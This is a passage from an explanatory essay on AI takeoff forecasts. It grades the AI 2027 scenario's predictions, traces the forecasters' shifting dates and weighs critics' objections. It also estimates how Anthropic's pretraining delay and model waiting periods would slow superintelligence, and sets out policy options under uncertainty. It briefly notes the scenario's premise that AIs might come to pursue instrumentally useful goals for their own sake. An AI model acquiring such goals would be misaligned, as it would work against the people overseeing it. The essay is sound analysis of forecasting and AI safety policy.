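| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably no substantial growth since February 2025 |

The forecast was most clearly wrong about the software score, which had to rise by 13 points to match the forecast but rose by 2.5. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and respondents to a separate survey had underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

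The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories first, but averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent. The choice of comparison also matters. The time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the faulty graph they had shared.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's post, had found the scenario about a month behind schedule at the end of September 2025. The post checked predictions for August, and the scenario had appeared in April, so the scenario was a month late after five months. That is a pace of a little over 80 percent, which is closer to 65 percent than a one-month delay might suggest. The post also noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

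### A fraction of the predicted speed-up

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, thought the average hid the most important result. In the same grading, the research speed-up from AI had progressed at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Takeoff depends far more on that speed-up than on a company's revenue or the size of its data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from setting the starting point too high. They had since decided that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the scenario. Suppose a forecaster thinks the speed-up is 1.15 and predicts a rise to 1.30, but later learns that it started at 1.03 and rose to 1.18. The speed-up grew by 0.15, as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 1.15, it grew by only 0.03, a fifth of the predicted rise.

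Newman accepted the explanation and corrected the post. The explanation rebuts the charge that AI's contribution had barely grown, but it also means the forecasters were wrong about how much AI was helping when they wrote, which should have been easier to judge than the future. Lifland added that even the grade was an educated guess.

The improvement to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026 came partly from new data, but the AI Futures Project had also removed old predictions from the average. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. The largest remaining error was about public attention. The forecasters had expected a survey to show AI becoming more and more important to the public, but it showed no change.

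The scenario's predictions about governments were less accurate than its numerical ones. In the story, China has merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project found no sign of this, although the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the predicted six. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure against hackers than the scenario's leading company.

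### The dates moved later, then earlier

According to Lifland on AXRP, the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published it, his median was already later. These are the forecasters' median dates for an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
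|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Corrections and a rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

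The last row gives the range across all the forecasters. Since August, they have also stated that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows progress, which some of them had not assumed before.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said that time horizons had kept growing quickly with new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long they take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for the automated coder moved by roughly a year and a half in total, so about a third of the change came from his new view of the time horizon required.

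For the revenue method in the August update, the forecasters linked revenue to AI capability because revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. For the coding method, they used surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI sped up their work rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Taken literally, the gain over working without AI (0.25, then 3) doubled about every two months. But the first survey covered only 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two results are not quite comparable. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's guess of 2 times is between METR's figures and the Anthropic staff's later estimate.

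Kokotajlo also used the grading of AI 2027 as a forecasting method. If progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. This moved his date forward by only a month. Lifland again set his own date later than the model's. He was glad he had done so in 2025, when the model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030.

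Less than three months later, METR's assessment changed the forecasts far more than either update had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind it. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which fits the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. With the same 80 percent share, AI's contribution would then be a factor of about 1.2 or 2.4.

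Anthropic gave some support to the higher figures. Cotra reports that before its stock market listing, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Lifland's median moved four years later in nine months, then moved earlier by even more in the next ten. Good forecasters should update when the evidence changes, but at any point in that period, Lifland's published median was a poor guide to what he would think a year later. Kokotajlo ended up close to where he had started, so someone who had ignored all his updates would now hold almost the same view as he does.

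### Successes from before the speed-up

Nearly all the successes in this record come from periods when people did the research. That is true of the 53 technologies, even though computers helped engineers design better chips. It is also true of most of what AI 2027 got right about 2025, such as revenue, the growth of computing power, and agents that were impressive but unreliable. None of these results shows what happens when AIs take over the research.

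Newman wrote that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slow, complicated change make much the same predictions until AI becomes very powerful. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence for either side. Newman had first written that the two views don't diverge at all before AI becomes very powerful, but changed this to "much" after Lifland objected that there would be some earlier evidence, though people would need to interpret it carefully.

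The research speed-up is the best early evidence of this kind and the measure that matters most for takeoff. The forecasters have misjudged it in both directions. They overestimated it in early 2025, and their model later underestimated how large it would be by November 2026. The scenario came closer but placed the speed-up five months too late, although its timeline was too fast on most other measures.

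A good record on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various dangers to humanity by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Short-range accuracy may still be a sign of long-range accuracy, because nobody yet knows whose long-range estimates are right. But the most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-range future that others could adopt.

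Forecasts about the period after the speed-up can soon be tested for the first time, because the filtered model's median date for the superhuman AI researcher is only a few months away. The simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give mid-2028 at the latest, a date based on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can also be tested soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this prediction was unlikely to come true, and expressed the wish that Anthropic had also predicted what people should see along the way.

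## Is a forecast past this point speculation, and what can it justify?

People call takeoff forecasts speculation for different reasons. Some object that a fleet of AI coders like this has never existed, or that the forecasters made up the inputs. Others think the story is too detailed to be likely, or that nobody could check it until it was too late to matter. A forecast may be open to only some of these objections. For example, a range of dates for superintelligence contains no story, and anyone can check a prediction about next spring soon enough to matter.

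### No past cases to learn from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case against looking so far ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they don't know what will come after the world they describe. They explain that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

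Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology helps or harms people only once somebody uses it. Putting it to use takes time, because companies have to build products, workers have to learn new habits, and laws and organisations have to change. An AI that improved its own design would not remove those obstacles, so they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AIs do start to improve themselves.

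This forecast also covers the period after the fleet starts work, and it relies on a comparison with electricity. Unlike electricity, though, the fleet could do research to improve its own technology, and the two sides disagree about how much that difference matters. If the fleet has no precedent, that weakens both the comparison with electricity and the forecast in AI 2027.

The forecasters often say that people who refuse to forecast still rely on an unstated forecast. When they asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, the two answered that it would be much like 2025. A finance ministry that leaves takeoff out of its ten-year plan has planned for a world without one, even if nobody there considered the question.

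*AI 2027* accepts that there are no comparable cases and likens its task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, except that the fleet is even further from anything in the past. It considers the attempt still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to play out a war over Taiwan. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again.

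The comparison with war games is reasonable, but it supports only part of what AI 2027 tries to do. Officers play a Taiwan war game to find out what they have overlooked, and don't treat the result as the probability that Taiwan would fall. AI 2027 was useful in this way at least once. On AXRP, Lifland said that the team tried to write a hopeful ending in which a slowdown of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required governments to cooperate in ways the team found hard to believe. That difficulty is worth knowing about even if every date in the scenario is wrong. But AI 2027 also states that its goal is predictive accuracy, and a war game can't show that a prediction is accurate.

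### Numbers made from guesses

Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, read the scenario for a New York Times column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He favoured forecasts in general but said that this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence", or in how AI is really developing. The forecasters' own account of their methods gives his criticism some support, because several important inputs came from polls of a few friends and others from intuition. A simulation that draws such inputs thousands of times produces smooth curves and exact percentages, which can make the guesses look like measurements.

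Lifland largely accepts that these forecasts depend on intuition. When the host of AXRP asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data, get 2045 instead of 2027, and be just as justified, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now. He expects it to last until people find a trend that most of them would extend in roughly the same way, and roughly agree on what level of it would count as an automated coder. METR's time horizons came closer to being such a trend than anything before them, but AIs can now do nearly all of METR's test tasks. Measuring how much AI speeds people up is also getting harder, because hardly anyone will agree to work without it.

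The forecasters defend their work by arguing that everyone's view of the future rests on guesses, and that it is better to write those guesses down. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a great deal when the survey asked, for example, for the year by which something would be 50 percent likely instead of the probability that it would happen by a given year. Someone who keeps a forecast in their head may never notice such an inconsistency, whereas a model derives both answers from the same inputs.

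Published guesses are also easier for others to correct, as when titotal and Peter Johnson corrected the 2025 timelines model. But publishing a guess doesn't make it more likely to be right unless critics are willing to do that work. The AI 2027 team planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how little good work followed. He wishes more people would pick the input they think is most wrong and explain why.

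### Detail makes a story convincing and unlikely

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. People often judge that it is, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though the first question covered every way relations might break down, including over an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

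AI 2027 is full of specific events, each of which makes the plot easier to follow but less likely to come true. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that China steals a leading model, a 40 percent chance that an insider then leaks a memo to the press, and a 30 percent chance that a committee then votes on whether to slow down. The chance of all three is 6 percent. Lifland said on AXRP that one reason for writing a scenario was that it feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. But the plot adds no evidence about how fast research will go, so some of its power to persuade comes only from its being a story. The New York Times columnist worried that dramatic stories leave out duller futures, such as one in which AI mostly behaves well and causes little trouble.

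Any detailed account of the future is improbable, including the one that will turn out to be true. A month-by-month story of gradual progress would be just as unlikely. Unlikely details in one story of a fast takeoff don't reduce the combined probability of all fast takeoffs, which is the probability that matters. Lifland says the team accepted unlikely details because specific claims give other people something to argue with. The team added a second ending partly because they feared that a single one would make them look more certain than they were.

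Takeoff models avoid the fallacy in one respect. A takeoff of less than a year requires several conditions to hold at once, such as a large research speed-up and a short distance to superintelligence. The simulation samples all the inputs together and counts how often takeoff is fast, so its estimate already accounts for how rarely those conditions occur together.

### Predictions nobody can score in time

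Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the effort to predict AI is misdirected, because nobody has a good way to settle who was right. They doubt people would know if a company had built human-level AI, because the idea is so vague. The two camps disagree even about things they can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure the present better. They run a project that tests AI agents, and they want to turn it into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work.

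They also decline to write a rival scenario, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the worldview of AI 2027. This is consistent with their view, but it gives other people fewer claims to check. They have made some testable ones, for example that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events.

For a while, there was hardly anything to test. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised to find none. Partly as a result, the two groups wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk later that year.

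The forecasts for next year are much further apart. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. By the end of 2027, it should be easy to tell who was closer. But if Kokotajlo is right, the answer will come too late for anyone to prepare, so this complaint is partly justified. The best available remedy is to grade the early parts of a forecast, as the AI 2027 team has done.

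### What the two camps agree on

The joint essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. All five expect that when AI takes over one part of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, so progress will accelerate "but not dramatically so". They agree that the world will not be normal if strong AGI arrives within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because they think nobody can build it without long experience in the real world.

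The fleet is not strong AGI, because it is guaranteed to match top people only at coding. So the two camps seem to have roughly the same forecast for its first weeks, although they didn't say how large a speed-up would count as dramatic. Many people would use that word for the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated.

One of their shared forecasts has already failed. All five expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AIs were proving major theorems by September 2026. Both sides were too cautious, so a forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it.

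Their agreement on policy has lasted better, and none of it requires knowing when takeoff will begin. They supported measures they considered sensible in any future, including independent audits of AI companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They opposed letting current AIs control nuclear weapons or data centres, and they wanted governments to watch for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret.

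### Which claims have support

A takeoff forecast contains several kinds of claim, and some have much better support than others:

| Kind of claim | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statement | If the returns parameter stays above 1, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips | Mathematics, as long as research roughly follows the equation |
| Which inputs matter most | A very fast takeoff depends more on research taste than on coding | Trying different inputs in the model |
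| Broad range | Takeoff could last less than a year or more than ten | The spread of inputs that informed people find reasonable |
| Single date | A superhuman AI researcher in February 2027 | One set of inputs, many of them guesses |
| Month-by-month events | China steals a leading model in early 2027 | The authors' sense of what is plausible |
| The AIs' goals | AIs come to want, for its own sake, whatever is useful for almost any goal | One guess among several |

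Conditional statements are the safest part of a takeoff model because they still hold when estimates of the inputs change. Knowing which inputs matter most helps researchers decide what to measure, such as research taste.

A forecast with a broad range can still help in judging plans. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence, with about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years. Anyone who accepts these numbers can't be certain that there will be time to react or that everything will be over within months, so a plan that depends on either would be a gamble.

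The exact months in AI 2027 have less support than the appendices might suggest, because they did not come from the forecast calculations. Lifland said the team finished its timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the takeoff by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story. The team made few changes, so the forecasts mainly explain its reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find social events harder to predict than technical ones. They describe the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as "eerily accurate" but say the social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction. They add that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the wave of AI-manipulated elections that many had predicted did not happen.

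Many people in AI safety believe that AIs will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world almost at once. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) points out that each of these beliefs combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can accept that AIs will do more and more of the research while doubting that they will do all of it by 2028. The evidence for the direction is stronger because it doesn't depend on the value of the returns parameter.

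### Six weeks, or two to three days

A recent dispute shows how much a single figure from a takeoff model can support. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. The blog post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

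Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

Both descriptions could be right, because Amodei compared the six weeks with the gap between rival companies, while Lifland asked how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic's researchers continue their work while the training run is delayed, and they can apply whatever they learn to the run when it starts.

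A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that research goes at speed a with the models the company already has, and that the new model would raise this to speed b. A delay of D days then costs the company D × (b − a) days' worth of research. At the new speed, making up that loss takes

D × (1 − a/b) days

If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, a 42-day delay puts the company 2.4 days behind schedule, which is within Lifland's range. The company falls 14 days behind if the model would make research 50 percent faster, and 21 days behind if it would double the speed. The loss would be smaller if the calculation included the better methods that the later run can use and any chips that the delay frees for experiments. The model behind Lifland's figure is far more detailed, but it also depends on an assumption about how much a newly pretrained model adds to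 what the company could do without it.

The effect should be less than six weeks even without a takeoff model to estimate it, because at worst the company would do everything it had planned six weeks later. The model is needed only for the claim that the effect is closer to three days than to three weeks, and that claim is much less certain. If another company would reach the dangerous level first, a delay at Anthropic would give the world no extra time.

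Lifland's figure has one advantage over a forecast date because it is the difference between two forecasts, one with the delay and one without. If superintelligence comes three years later than the model predicts, both forecasts are wrong by about three years, but the difference between them may still be roughly right. Mistakes about how training works don't cancel this way, and the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model only in August.

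Amodei also promised that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of such waiting periods, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything | Delay to superintelligence |
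|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because the company repeats it with every model. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor also arrives later. On these figures, each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by more than two days, while each day of the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by about an hour and a half.

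Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't an independent check. The figure of 126 days also looks more exact than it is. Lifland warned that the estimates for the longer wait were medians of wide distributions, and said they generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model.

The comparison between the two measures is fairly well supported, because repeatedly waiting to use new models for research should slow progress more than delaying one training run while research continues. The six weeks may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment, and the two to three days don't measure either.

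### Acting without a date

Patel's guests disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that the world needs a sensible plan in either case. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo wants to slow the companies down substantially.

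One way to choose a policy is to weight each outcome by its probability. The losses in this table are invented, and a lower number is better:

| Policy | Loss if progress is gradual | Loss if there is an explosion | Average loss at 20 percent | Average loss at 50 percent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Prepare to slow down if necessary | 10 | 35 | 15 | 22.5 | 25 |
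| Pause now | 30 | 10 | 26 | 20 | 30 |

With these numbers, someone who gives an explosion a 20 percent chance should prepare, and someone who gives it 50 percent should pause. For both, preparing is still better than doing nothing. But at 10 percent, the bottom of Erdil's range, doing nothing is better than preparing, with an average loss of 10 instead of 12.5. The best policy depends heavily on these probabilities, and forecasters revise them every few months, so the method is awkward to use.

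The other way is to choose a policy that does tolerably well in many futures, without saying how likely each of them is. The last column of the table does this using regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a particular future than the best policy for that future. Doing nothing has a regret of 90 if there is an explosion, since pausing would have led to a loss of only 10. Preparing is the best policy by this test because its largest regret, 25, is smaller than any other policy's.

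This avoids arguments about whether a probability is 20 or 50 percent, but somebody still has to decide which futures to include and how bad each would be. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If that risk made the loss from pausing during an explosion 60 instead of 10, pausing would be worse than preparing in both futures. Takeoff models can help people choose which futures to include, even if nobody trusts the models' probabilities, because they show which futures are consistent with what people know about research.

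A policy can also change the probabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what companies and governments do, and he rejects comparing it to a dice roll with fixed odds.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, is close to the middle row of the table. The signatories accepted that nobody can predict exactly how much automated research will accelerate progress, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that countries could use to slow AI development if they had to.

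Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to aim for resilience, which means being able to cope with harm nobody foresaw, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Resilience works well in a wide range of futures as long as institutions have time to notice a problem and respond. They might not have that time if takeoff lasted only a few months, so this approach also relies on a forecast that change will be fairly slow.

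At the other extreme, Jurkovic (2026) plans for a short timeline in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the 2025 timelines forecast, thinks that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028. He therefore argues that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety should switch to efforts that could bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. If superintelligence is ten years away, those who switch will have dropped slower projects that would have had time to succeed.

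There is a good argument for taking some of that risk. Lifland said on AXRP that slow takeoffs feel less pressing because people can deal with them later, but they can't do that with fast ones. This justifies giving fast takeoffs more attention than their probability alone would suggest. The argument is weaker when preparing for a fast takeoff uses up something people would need in a slow one, such as public trust.

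The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The date is a target, not a forecast. Lifland's argument for a long delay is that nobody is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. That argument would be almost as strong if takeoff lasted three years instead of one, so it depends more on a judgement about safety research than on the takeoff model.

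Uncertainty can be a reason to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. The critics' claim that nobody can predict what comes after the fleet is likewise no reason to think it will be safe. But the analogy leaves out other drivers. If they keep going, stopping one car achieves much less, which is why Lifland wants the United States to pause and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.
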